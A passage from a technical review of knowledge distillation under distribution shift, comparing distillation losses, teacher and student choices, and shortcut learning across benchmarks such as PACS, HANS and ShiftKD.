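As a toy example, suppose the app only has to tell dogs from horses. A shape feature $x_1$ is 1 for a dog and −1 for a horse. A background feature $x_2$ is 3 indoors and −3 outdoors. The background values are larger to represent a cue that is easier to pick up. In the training photographs, every dog is indoors and every horse is outdoors. The teacher uses only shape, and its logit for "dog" minus its logit for "horse" is $2x_1$, so it gives the label "dog" a probability of 0.88 for every dog.

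The student computes $a x_1 + b x_2$, with both weights starting at zero. Gradient descent changes $b$ three times as fast as $a$, because $x_2$ is three times as large, and training ends at $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.6$. For an indoor dog the student's output is $0.2 + 1.8 = 2$, and for an outdoor horse it is −2. Both outputs match the teacher's, so the divergence is zero at every temperature. For a dog in a field, however, the teacher's output is still 2, while the student's is $0.2 - 1.8 = -1.6$, which gives "dog" a probability of only 0.17.

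A dog in a field is a case of correlation shift. To illustrate diversity shift, we can add a feature $x_3$ that is 1 if the picture has pencil lines and 0 otherwise. It is 0 in every training photograph, so its weight never affects the loss and keeps its starting value. When the user shows the app a drawing, that arbitrary value changes the student's answer.

More photographs of the same kind would not correct either error. A few photographs of outdoor dogs would correct the first error, because the student's outputs for them would differ from the teacher's, although rare exceptions add little to an average loss. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that their students fell short because distillation had never included the teacher's outputs for unusual inputs. When they also trained the student to match the teacher on distorted images, its accuracy on DOSCO-2k rose from 47.4% to 50.5%. This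 supports their argument, but the gain closed only about a quarter of the gap.

### Students match their teachers imperfectly even on familiar data

The student in the toy example at least matched its teacher in training. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, found that real students often do not manage even this. They trained students on the teacher's outputs alone, without labels, and measured agreement, the share of inputs for which student and teacher choose the same class. These are some of their results on familiar test data:

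| Task | Teacher | Student | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5, a small early network | LeNet-5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes | ResNet-20 | ResNet-20 | 77.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble of five ResNet-56s | ResNet-56 | at most 86 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 85.5 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | ResNet-50 | 88.4 |

Some of these students have exactly the same architecture as their teacher. They could match it perfectly by having the same weights, so lack of capacity cannot explain the disagreement. Stanton and colleagues considered two other explanations:

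- **Identifiability:** the training inputs may not be enough to single out the teacher's function, as in the toy example. Adding artificial images did raise agreement on the test data, but it stayed below 80% for a ResNet-56 imitating another ResNet-56.
- **Optimisation:** training may fail to find weights that match the teacher even on the training inputs. A ResNet-20 student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 epochs, and on 83% after 5,000.

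One experiment tested the second explanation by starting the student at different points between random weights and the teacher's final weights. A student that started a quarter of the way to the teacher still matched it poorly, but one that started three eighths of the way reached nearly 100% agreement. A good solution therefore existed, but ordinary training did not find it. Extra inputs determine the teacher's function more fully but make it harder to fit, so easing one problem worsens the other.

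Disagreement with the teacher is not always harmful. The ResNet-50 student on ImageNet scored 75.3% against its teacher's 74.8%, whereas a perfect imitator would have matched the teacher's score. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, adding artificial images brought a student closer to a teacher of the same size but lowered the student's accuracy. When the teacher was a more accurate ensemble of three networks, the same change slightly raised the student's accuracy. Closer imitation should therefore matter most where the teacher is much better than the student, as it was on shifted data in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Stanton and colleagues did not test on shifted data.

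Later studies disagree about how closely agreement and accuracy are related. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) studied students with the same architecture as their teachers on small datasets. Agreement was always below 100%, but students that agreed more with their teachers also improved more. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and performance in language models, and a negative correlation on two sets of arithmetic problems. High agreement therefore does not guarantee that a student is accurate, so accuracy has to be measured separately.

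### How much does size explain?

Stanton and colleagues' students were about as large as their teachers or, when the teacher was an ensemble, as one of its members. Doubling a student's depth raised its agreement with the teacher by only two or three percentage points. Networks that run on phones are often far smaller than their teachers, so Zhou and colleagues' comparison of large and tiny networks is more relevant to them. All four networks below learned from labels alone, and their accuracies are averages over DOSCO-2k.

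| Network | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds per image (millions) | Familiar data (%) | Shifted data (%) | Deficit to ResNet-50, familiar | Deficit to ResNet-50, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 4,134 | 77.4 | 60.2 | – | – |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 1.50 | 61 | 64.0 | 42.9 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| MobileNetV2-Tiny | 0.75 | 65 | 63.6 | 42.0 | 13.8 | 18.2 |
| MCUNet | 0.74 | 145 | 66.8 | 46.4 | 10.6 | 13.8 |

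Every tiny network trails ResNet-50 on familiar data, and the gap is three to four and a half points wider on shifted data. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in capacity. Parameter count is only a crude measure of capacity, though. MCUNet has half as many parameters as MobileNetV3-Small and is more accurate on both kinds of data, perhaps because it does more than twice as much computation per image.

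A small network may also score low because it fails to find a better solution with only 1,600 training images per dataset, even if it could represent one. MobileNetV3-Small scored 42.9% on shifted data, but the same network reached 50.5% when Zhou and colleagues distilled it with distorted images. At least 7.6 of the 17.3 points therefore came from how they had trained the network, not from a limit on what it can represent. The remaining 9.7 points could have either cause.

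Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, give a theoretical account of what size contributes. Let $G_T$ and $G_S$ be the teacher's and student's generalisation gaps, meaning the expected loss on new data minus the loss on the data each was trained on. Then

$$G_S \le G_T + \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

where $\sigma$ reflects how much the teacher's generalisation gap varies between training sets, and $K$ is the divergence between the two training processes. In a simplified linear model, the bound on $K$ includes one term for the teacher's errors and another for the part of the teacher's function that the student cannot represent. As the training set grows, the contribution of the teacher's errors to the bound shrinks towards zero, but that of the student's limited capacity does not. More data would thus not make up for a student that is too small. The theorem assumes that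 the new data come from the training distribution, so it gives no guarantee for drawings if the training set contains only photographs.

A capable teacher can make a limited student worse. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves that, in a two-layer network, a student memorises noise in examples it cannot learn if the teacher gives confident answers for them. The noise eventually outweighs what the student had learned correctly. A teacher that is unsure about those examples does less damage. The theory concerns robustness to small, deliberately chosen changes to an input, and nobody has shown that the same mechanism operates when a student trained on photographs is tested on drawings.

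### Shortcuts from the teacher and from the data

*Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* proposes two ways a student can acquire a shortcut. The student may learn it from the training data, even if the teacher mostly does not use it. The student may also copy the teacher on examples where the teacher relies on the shortcut.

*Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the clearest evidence about shortcuts in distilled models. The main task, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, sentences that share many words often follow from each other, so word overlap is a useful shortcut. This shortcut fails on the HANS test set. For example, "the judge saw the dancer" does not imply "the dancer saw the judge", although the words are the same. The teacher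 is BERT-base, a language model with 109 million parameters, and the smaller models have 66 million each.

| Model | MNLI, familiar (%) | HANS, shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2 | 59.8 |
| DistilBERT, distilled | 82.3 | 51.2 |
| MiniLM, distilled | 83.1 | 51.4 |
| First six layers of BERT-base, undistilled | 80.8 | 51.6 |
| Six-layer model pretrained from scratch, undistilled | 81.6 | 52.2 |

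DistilBERT trails BERT-base by 1.9 points on MNLI and by 8.6 on HANS. It beats the undistilled models by 0.7 to 1.5 points on MNLI but scores 0.4 to 1.0 points below them on HANS. Du and colleagues conclude that distillation itself contributes substantially to the lack of robustness. The evidence for this is weak, because all four small models score close to the 50% that guessing would give on HANS and differ little from one another. On another task, recognising questions with the same meaning, DistilBERT beat both undistilled models on both shifted test sets.

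DistilBERT and MiniLM also cannot have copied BERT's shortcuts for MNLI, because they imitated BERT during general pretraining and only afterwards learned MNLI, from human labels. They must have picked up the word-overlap shortcut mainly from the MNLI data. Imitating the teacher on the task itself helped slightly. When Du and colleagues distilled a BERT that had already learned MNLI into MiniLM, accuracy on HANS rose from 51.4% to 53.7%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 83.1%.

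Du and colleagues also divided the MNLI test examples into easy ones, which a shortcut can solve, and hard ones. The difference in accuracy between the two sets was 16.1 points for a BERT with 40% of its weights removed and 22.7 points with 85% removed. The heavier pruning reduced accuracy more on the hard examples than on the easy ones, but distilled networks may behave differently from pruned ones.

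Newer models still have this problem. In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, the vanilla students from the DeBERTa-v3 and Qwen-2.5 families score about 82% on MNLI and 52% on HANS. Adding paraphrases that disrupt the shortcuts raised the DeBERTa student's HANS score from 52.3% to 61.0%. Giving less weight to examples on which the teacher's answers were unstable added only another 0.5 points. This suggests the data were the main source of that student's shortcuts. For the Qwen student, the paraphrases added 1.1 points and the weighting 2.2, so copying the teacher may have mattered more for that student.

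On ColorMNIST, teacher and student both rely on colour, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a case of the student inheriting the teacher's bias. However, the undistilled network also relies on colour, and it has no teacher to copy. In another of their experiments, the teacher scored 23.8%, its student 10.3% and an undistilled network 10.2%. This student relied on colour more heavily than its teacher did. A teacher trained to avoid the shortcut scored 26.6%, but its student still scored only 11.4%. The evidence of copying would be clearer if a student did worse than the undistilled network because it imitated a biased teacher.

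### Which causes matter under which shift

Under diversity shift, the training data contain no information about the new style. A student that has seen only photographs can recognise a drawing only if the features it has already learned also work on drawings. Missing inputs and limited capacity are therefore the most likely causes of a gap between teacher and student, and the results on DOSCO-2k and PACS fit this. On PACS, the gap was much larger for MobileNetV3-Small than for ResNet-18, although the two studies also trained their networks differently.

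Under correlation shift, a shortcut such as the background of an image predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in the shifted data. Imitating the teacher more closely on the training inputs may not help, because a student that uses the background can match a teacher that uses shape on those inputs. Size may still matter if only the larger network learns the harder cue, as BERT-base did to some extent for HANS. If the teacher relies on the shortcut as much as the student does, both fail on the shifted data and there may be no gap between them, so a small gap there is not evidence that distillation succeeded.

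### The mutual-information identity

Zhang and colleagues try to describe all of these failures with one equation from information theory. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. It is zero if the two are independent, and 1 bit if each reveals the outcome of the same fair coin toss. Let $S$ be the student's answer, $T$ the teacher's and $Y$ the true label. The chain rule allows one to split the information that $S$ carries about $T$ and $Y$ together in two ways:

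$$I(S;T,Y) = I(S;T) + I(S;Y \mid T)$$

$$I(S;T,Y) = I(S;Y) + I(S;T \mid Y)$$

Setting the right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

$$I(S;Y) = I(S;T) + I(S;Y \mid T) - I(S;T \mid Y)$$

Zhang and colleagues call $I(S;Y)$ the supervised goal and $I(S;T)$ the distillation goal. They use "domain-invariant" for $I(S;Y \mid T)$, the information about the label that is in the student's answer but not the teacher's, and "domain-variant" for $I(S;T \mid Y)$, the information the two networks' answers share beyond the label. They argue that under distribution shift the domain-invariant term falls and the domain-variant term rises, which lowers $I(S;Y)$.

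The equation holds for any three random variables, whether the student is good or useless, so it cannot explain why a student fails. The names "domain-invariant" and "domain-variant" are interpretations of its terms, and ColorMNIST provides counterexamples to both. Suppose teacher and student both classify by shape alone, which is right 75% of the time, and always give the same answer. Then $I(S;T)$ is 1 bit, $I(S;Y)$ is 0.19 bits and the "domain-variant" term is 0.81 bits, although neither network uses colour. If instead the teacher uses only shape and the student only colour, the "domain-invariant" term in the training data is 0.30 bits, all of it from the colour shortcut.

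Mutual information can also rise while accuracy falls. A student that uses only colour is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test, yet $I(S;Y)$ rises from 0.39 to 0.53 bits. In a two-class problem, an answer that is nearly always wrong is informative because one can reverse it, but the phone app has no means of detecting that its answers need reversing.

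## Choosing what the student copies

Vanilla distillation passes on only the teacher's final probabilities. In the toy example with dogs and horses, the student reproduced those probabilities exactly on the training photographs while relying on the background, which the teacher ignored. A student that also has to reproduce what happens inside the teacher might be less free to do this. Researchers have proposed many losses with that aim, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether any of them helps the student cope with shifted data.

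### How ShiftKD compares methods

ShiftKD compares more than 30 methods, including ways of changing the training data and of running the training, but it keeps these other choices fixed when it compares distillation losses. The teacher is a ResNet-50 and the student a ResNet-18, and both start from ImageNet weights. The teacher trains on the source domains, and the student then learns from the same images. Zhang and colleagues ran each loss with three random seeds on PACS, OfficeHome, DomainNet, CelebA-Blond and ColorMNIST. They chose which version of each student to test by its accuracy on validation images from the training domains. They did not use the target domain to choose, just as the makers of the phone app would have to choose without any drawings.

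They write the loss in a general form:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{KL}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{CE}} + \beta L_{\text{reg}}$$

The first two terms are the vanilla loss, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ is the term the alternative method adds, with weight $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is the same throughout, a student that scores below the vanilla student would have done better without the extra term or with a smaller $\beta$.

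### Outputs, features and relations

The methods fall into three families, depending on whether the student copies the teacher's outputs, its internal features or the relations the teacher finds between examples.

Vanilla distillation and decoupled knowledge distillation (DKD) both belong to the output-based family. DKD splits the divergence into two parts. The first compares how the teacher and student divide probability between the true class and all the wrong classes together, and the second compares how they divide it among the wrong classes. The vanilla loss multiplies the second part by the teacher's total probability for the wrong classes, which is only 0.13 for the dog photograph at temperature 1. DKD gives each part its own weight, so the student can still learn from a confident teacher that the dog looks more like a horse than like a guitar.

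Feature-based methods look inside the network. Each group of blocks in a ResNet turns the image into a stack of grids called feature maps, and each grid records how strongly some pattern is present at each place in the image. FitNet, which Mansourian and colleagues describe as the start of feature distillation, works as follows:

1. Run a training image through both networks and take their feature maps at a chosen "hint" layer. After the third of its four groups of blocks, ResNet-50 has 1,024 grids of 14 by 14 numbers, while ResNet-18 has 256.
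2. Convert the student's 256 grids into 1,024 with a small trainable layer, the regressor.
3. Compute the average squared difference between the converted maps and the teacher's.
4. Adjust the student and the regressor to reduce this difference, and discard the regressor after training.

Neuron selectivity transfer (NST) is less strict. It treats each grid as a pattern of where the network responds, and trains the student so that its collection of patterns resembles the teacher's, without pairing individual grids.

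Relation-based methods compare examples with one another. Probabilistic knowledge transfer (PKT) takes a batch of images and represents each one by the list of numbers that enters the network's last layer. If $t_i$ is the teacher's list for image $i$, PKT turns the similarities between images into probabilities:

$$p_{j \mid i} = \frac{k(t_i, t_j)}{\sum_{m \neq i} k(t_i, t_m)}, \qquad k(a,b) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}\right)$$

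The fraction in $k$ is the cosine of the angle between two lists, so $k$ is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they point in opposite directions. The student's lists give a second set of probabilities $q_{j \mid i}$, and the loss is the divergence between the two sets. Suppose a batch contains a dog, a horse and a guitar, and the teacher's cosines are 0.6 for dog and horse and −0.6 for dog and guitar. Then $k$ is 0.8 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second. These sum to 1, so they are also the probabilities. If the student's cosines for the two pairs are equal, its probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and the divergence is 0.19. PKT needs no regressor, because the teacher's lists can be longer than the student's.

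Researchers disagree about how to classify some methods, which affects what one can conclude about the families. Zhang and colleagues class DKD as relation-based, along with ReviewKD, which matches feature maps across several layers. *REDistill* (Týbl, 2026) treats DKD as output-based and ReviewKD as feature-based, which fits the definitions above better.

### The main results

The table shows average accuracy on shifted data for some of the methods. The last column, which leaves out ColorMNIST, is calculated from the other four scores.

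| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet | CelebA-Blond | ColorMNIST | All five | Without ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 82.6 | 70.7 | 38.8 | 84.7 | 11.9 | 57.8 | 69.2 |
| No distillation | 76.0 | 63.5 | 34.4 | 83.9 | 11.0 | 53.8 | 64.4 |
| Vanilla | 81.1 | 65.4 | 37.5 | 84.6 | 12.9 | 56.3 | 67.2 |
| DKD | 81.0 | 65.9 | 37.2 | 84.8 | 11.6 | 56.1 | 67.2 |
| NST | 82.1 | 65.7 | 38.1 | 84.8 | 10.7 | 56.3 | 67.6 |
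| Attention transfer (AT) | 80.7 | 65.5 | 37.4 | 84.6 | 10.7 | 55.8 | 67.1 |
| FitNet | 73.2 | 60.5 | 23.9 | 85.8 | 11.7 | 51.0 | 60.8 |
| PKT | 81.5 | 65.7 | 37.9 | 84.5 | 12.2 | 56.3 | 67.4 |
| Similarity-preserving (SP) | 81.6 | 65.2 | 34.7 | 84.6 | 11.1 | 55.4 | 66.5 |
| Relational (RKD) | 76.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 84.4 | 10.2 | 50.4 | 60.5 |

AT sums all of each network's grids into a map of where the network responds most strongly, then matches the student's map to the teacher's. SP compares tables of similarities between images, much as PKT does, and RKD compares the distances and angles between images' features.

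Vanilla distillation helps most on PACS, where it closes about 78% of the gap between the undistilled student and the teacher. Its average over the five datasets is 56.3%, and no alternative improves on that by more than PKT's 0.05 points, which is far too small a lead to matter. FitNet and RKD do worse on average than the undistilled student. RKD scores 17 points below that student on OfficeHome but a point above it on DomainNet.

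ColorMNIST should not count in this ranking, because the teacher and all the students score close to the 10% that colour alone would give. A student with 12.9% is not meaningfully better at recognising digits than one with 10.7%, and some methods' scores vary by more than a point between seeds. Yet a difference of this size is enough to decide first place, since NST leads vanilla by 0.5 points on the other four datasets but loses that lead when ColorMNIST is included in the average.

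NST's 0.9-point lead over vanilla on PACS is weak evidence that it is better, because the standard deviations over three seeds are 0.3 for NST and 0.65 for vanilla, and NST is the best of more than a dozen methods. The labels for NST and SP also seem to be swapped in either the main table or the appendix. On PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, the appendix's per-domain scores for NST average to the main table's scores for SP, and vice versa. One of the two methods did slightly better than vanilla, but it isn't clear which.

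A method's family is a weak predictor of how well it will do. Zhang and colleagues conclude that relation-based methods are more reliable than feature-based ones, and with their grouping, relation-based methods average 1.4 points more. The difference falls to 0.3 points if we move DKD to the output-based family, and ReviewKD and another method that matches features layer by layer to the feature-based family. Each family also contains a method that roughly equals vanilla distillation and one that does worse than no distillation.

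Students with similar average accuracy can perform very differently on individual domains. On PACS, the averages for DKD and vanilla differ by only 0.1 points, but DKD is 5.3 points better on sketches (74.7% against 69.4%) and 3.1 points worse on photographs. The phone app's makers already have a student that handles photographs, so they might well prefer DKD. I would not be confident in this from PACS alone, and DomainNet gives little support, where DKD is 0.5 points worse than vanilla on sketches and 0.6 points better on quick line drawings.

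### Which layer to match

FitNet's creators usually chose a middle layer as the hint. Zhang and colleagues tested that choice on PACS by matching feature maps after each of the four groups of blocks in turn:

| Layer matched | Art | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (vanilla) | 81.5 | 78.1 | 95.4 | 69.4 | 81.1 |
| 1 | 74.5 | 75.3 | 91.0 | 62.0 | 75.7 |
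| 2 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 89.0 | 54.7 | 71.7 |
| 3 | 67.4 | 71.2 | 88.9 | 61.5 | 72.3 |
| 4 | 81.5 | 78.2 | 94.5 | 74.2 | 82.1 |

Matching any of the first three layers leaves the student slightly or clearly worse than the undistilled network, which scores 76.0%. Matching the fourth layer beats the undistilled network by a point, and all of that gain comes from sketches. FitNet scores 73.2% in the main comparison, close to the scores for layers 2 and 3, so its poor result may be due more to the choice of layer than to feature matching itself.

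Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each layer represents. Early layers respond to details such as colour, texture and edges, which change with a picture's style, while late layers respond to whole objects. A student that copies the early layers would therefore copy the style of the training images. *Casual Inference via Style Bias Deconfounding for Domain Generalization* (2025) starts from the same view of early and late layers.

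The results fit this explanation only in part. If style were the problem, matching layer 1 should do the most damage, but the drop is 5.4 points, compared with 9.4 for layer 2 and 8.8 for layer 3. Other work also suggests that style is not confined to early layers. *DomainDrop* (2023) trained classifiers to identify an image's domain from the features at each layer, and they did fairly well at all of them. In the paper that introduced PACS, Li and colleagues let a network learn how much of each layer to share across domains. The first three layers ended up heavily shared and the last three much less so. This shows that the same early filters are useful for photographs and sketches, although their responses to the two may still differ.

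Feature matching can also fail without any shift. In *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs*, Balachandran and Prashant (2026) added a FitNet-style loss at a middle layer to vanilla distillation and tested on familiar CIFAR-100 data. Accuracy fell in all 15 paired runs, by an average of 1.2 points for small ResNets and 0.4 for MobileNetV2. A student has fewer layers than its teacher and may need to compute the same answer differently, so forcing their middle layers to match could reduce accuracy on any test data. Matching the fourth layer is more like matching the outputs, because that layer feeds almost directly into the classifier. Separating this explanation from the one about style would require repeating the layer experiment on familiar images to see whether accuracy falls less.

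Layer choice does not always have such a large effect. *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) covers four classification and two generation tasks, and reports that matching intermediate layers usually helps but the choice of layers hardly matters. Those experiments did not focus on shifted data.

### What "vanilla is enough" rests on

Zhang and colleagues recommend vanilla distillation as sufficient, though they also call for new methods. Vanilla distillation is a reasonable starting point because it needs no access to the teacher's internal layers and no method in the table clearly beats it. But the recommendation is based largely on one pair of networks and on settings that may have favoured vanilla distillation.

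The weight $\beta$ is the main concern. Zhang and colleagues generally took it from the paper that proposed each method, where it had been chosen for familiar data and often for other networks. The values range from 0.02 to 30,000. Zhang and colleagues also mention a hyperparameter search, but they don't describe the listed weights as retuned for shift. With the same weight of 25, RKD collapsed on OfficeHome but not on DomainNet, possibly because a single value does not suit every dataset.

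Balachandran and Prashant show how much this can matter. For their smallest student, they varied the weight on attention transfer and compared each result with vanilla distillation:

| Weight on attention transfer | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.07 |
| 100 | −0.14 |
| 1,000 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | −6.78 |

The first figure is an average over three seeds, and the others come from a single seed. At the start of training, the usual weight of 1,000, which ShiftKD also uses, made the gradient of the extra term nearly 12 times as large as the vanilla loss's. For MobileNetV2 the ratio was about 5, so the same weight made the extra term relatively stronger for some students than for others.

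To interpret a weight, readers also need the exact formula it multiplies. Balachandran and Prashant at first summed the squared differences over a 32 by 32 map instead of averaging them, which made the loss 1,024 times too large without causing an error message. In another early version, the FitNet loss fell from 0.175 to 0.007 even though they had frozen the student, because the regressor had learned to output values near zero.

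Better tuning might not put the alternatives ahead. In the same study, lowering the FitNet weight from 30 to 0.3 reduced the damage from 2.7 points to almost nothing, but never produced a gain. Attention transfer brought one student's attention maps about 30 times closer to the teacher's on a selection of images, yet that student's average accuracy was slightly below vanilla's. ShiftKD may therefore exaggerate the harm from FitNet and RKD and still be right that extra loss terms seldom help.

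Results on familiar data are a poor guide to choosing a method for shifted data. Týbl compared DKD with vanilla distillation on 14 pairs of networks on CIFAR-100, keeping each method's settings the same for every pair. DKD did better on all 14, by 0.5 to 6.2 points, but it has no such advantage in ShiftKD. The shift may explain the difference, but so may ShiftKD's use of pretrained students or Týbl's settings for vanilla distillation. Those settings may have been poor, because in four of the 14 pairs the vanilla student did worse than the same network trained without a teacher.

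### Newer tests on shifted data

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report better results from distilling features or relations. *Multi-Source Collaborative Style Augmentation and Domain-Invariant Learning for Federated Domain Generalization* (2025) studies training in which each domain's data stay with their owner. On unseen domains, matching output probabilities helped only a little, and distilling the relations between classes did clearly better. In language models, *SimOPD* (2026) transfers similarity relations from teacher to student during training on mathematics. All the distillation methods tested there, including those without relations, improved on the initial student in other subjects. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also reports gains under distribution shift, but for distillation in general. During language-model pretraining, distillation improved prediction of out-of-distribution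 text by up to 8.9%, compared with at most 4.3% for familiar text.

*Generalizable Knowledge Distillation from Vision Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on diversity shift. The networks label every pixel of a street scene. The students train on video game images and are tested on photographs of real streets. The teacher, DINOv2, learned general features from a very large and varied image collection. Scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where a class's predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes.

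| Small student | Average mIoU on real streets (%) |
|---|---|
| No distillation | 37.2 |
| Feature matching and label training together | 46.4 |
| Feature matching first, then label training | 50.9 |
| The same, with feature matching on ImageNet beforehand | 53.1 |
| Full method | 54.1 |
| Teacher | 58.8 |

The second row, which Lv and colleagues call "vanilla KD", uses FitNet-style feature matching rather than the vanilla distillation of Hinton and colleagues. It gains 9.2 points, whereas FitNet hurt performance in ShiftKD. Matching features before training on labels adds another 4.5 points. Most of the last point gained comes from the loss specific to the full method, which lets each part of the student's image draw on related parts of the teacher's.

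Lv and colleagues argue that the two objectives conflict, because the student learns features that work only in the game from the labels and more general ones from the teacher. Cooper, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation*, also separate the two objectives. They train the body of the student on feature losses alone and report gains of up to 15% over standard approaches on ordinary image classification. However, when Lv and colleagues froze the student's features during label training, they gained only 0.1 points, so the labels did little harm once the features were in place. This result fits their argument less well, though the low learning rate they used for that part of the network may explain it.

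For correlation shift, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, built a test in which the teacher does not rely on the shortcut. The teacher is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and the student has to learn only five kinds of wading bird. In the distillation images, a handwritten digit in the corner reveals the bird: 0 for a spoonbill, 1 for a flamingo and so on. In the test images, the digits are random. Guessing would score 20%. These are the results when every image has a digit:

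| Teacher and student | Teacher (%) | Outputs only (%) | Best of three other feature methods (%) | SubDistill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and a smaller ResNet-18 | 97.2 | 45.6 | 61.6 | 86.4 |
| WideResNet-101 and MobileNetV4 | 98.4 | 32.0 | 30.7 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16 and EfficientFormerV2 | 99.6 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 58.3 |

SubDistill finds the directions in the teacher's features that matter most for the five birds, and trains the student to match the teacher along those directions at four layers. The student can predict which class the teacher will choose from the digit alone, but it has to use the bird to reproduce how one flamingo's features differ from another's. Chormai and colleagues covered parts of the images and found that the output-only student depended mainly on the digit, while the SubDistill student depended mainly on the bird.

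The size of SubDistill's advantage depends on validation images that a developer may not have. Chormai and colleagues chose each method's weight, and when to stop training, using images whose digits were random, like those in the test. Preparing such images requires knowing what the shortcut is. All the methods were tuned this way, yet two of the three pairs gained almost nothing from the other feature methods, so copying features is not enough in itself.

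These teachers differ from ShiftKD's in their training data. DINOv2 learned from far more varied images than its students did, and the bird classifiers were trained without the misleading digits. ShiftKD's teacher was trained on the same source images as its student. On ColorMNIST, its features depended on colour as much as its outputs did, so copying them more closely could not have taught the student to recognise the digits.

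## Choosing the teacher and the student

A teacher trained on the same images as its student, as in ShiftKD, may have little extra robustness to pass on. The evidence is mixed on whether choosing a better teacher improves the student. Some teachers that do better on shifted data produce worse students, and the distillation images can matter more than the choice between two teachers.

### A stronger teacher with the same training data

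Zhang and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with a different teacher, ResNeXt-50, which splits the computation in each block into parallel groups. They kept ResNet-18 as the student. The table shows accuracy on shifted data. LogitKD compares the teacher's and student's outputs by image, by batch and by class.

| Network | PACS, ResNet-50 teacher (%) | PACS, ResNeXt-50 teacher (%) | CelebA-Blond, ResNet-50 teacher (%) | CelebA-Blond, ResNeXt-50 teacher (%) |
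|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 82.6 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 84.3 |
| Vanilla student | 81.1 | 78.8 | 84.6 | 85.6 |
| Attention transfer student | 80.7 | 79.2 | 84.6 | 85.4 |
| DKD student | 81.0 | 80.5 | 84.8 | 84.9 |
| LogitKD student | 80.6 | 80.3 | 84.4 | 84.3 |

On PACS, the new teacher is 0.7 points better, but all four students are worse. The vanilla student loses 2.3 points, with the largest drop on cartoons (from 78.1% to 73.2%). On CelebA-Blond, the new teacher is slightly worse, but the vanilla student gains 1.1 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that distillation suppressed shortcuts that this teacher had learned.

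The experiment is presented as a test of a larger teacher, but the standard ResNeXt-50 is about the same size as ResNet-50, so the results don't show the effect of teacher size. The results do show that when two teachers are this close, the one that scores higher on shifted data may not produce the better student.

Zhang and colleagues also distilled DeiT-Small into four other networks on PACS. DeiT-Small is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and combines information across them. The teacher scored 81.2%. DeiT-Tiny and MobileViT-Small reached 75.2% and 75.6%, but ConvNeXt-Tiny averaged 68.7% and ViT-Tiny 63.7%.

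Size does not explain these differences. ConvNeXt-Tiny has about 28 million parameters, more than its teacher's 22 million. DeiT-Tiny and ViT-Tiny have the same architecture and normally differ only in their pretraining. ConvNeXt-Tiny's accuracy on sketches had a standard deviation of 27 points between runs, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. The training settings may not have suited every student.

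### The same teacher with different students

The next table shows the distillation gain on PACS for six students, in percentage points. In the name of a WRN (wide ResNet), the first number is the depth and the second is how many times wider its layers are than usual.

| Student | Parameters (millions) | Art | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
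| ResNet-18 | 11.4 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 0.2 | 9.7 | 5.1 |
| MobileNet-L | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| WRN-40-2 | 2.3 | 3.5 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −2.6 | −0.1 |
| MobileNet-S | 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| WRN-16-2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | −7.1 | −0.7 |

The 5.1-point gain in ShiftKD's main results is the best case. Zhang and colleagues suggest that very small networks may lack the capacity to benefit from the teacher, but ResNet-34, the largest student, gains only 0.8 points. It may already have performed close to the teacher without distillation, or it may have learned little from the teacher, and the gain alone does not show which.

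WRN-16-2's average is negative only because of sketches. On the other three styles, it gains 1.4 points on average. Distilling into this network would harm the phone app, which has to recognise drawings, but might slightly benefit an app that identifies subjects in paintings.

### A teacher trained to avoid the shortcut

If a teacher relies on a shortcut, one remedy is to retrain it with invariant risk minimisation, which favours features that support the same classifier in every training environment. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

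$$\min_f \sum_e \left[ R_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

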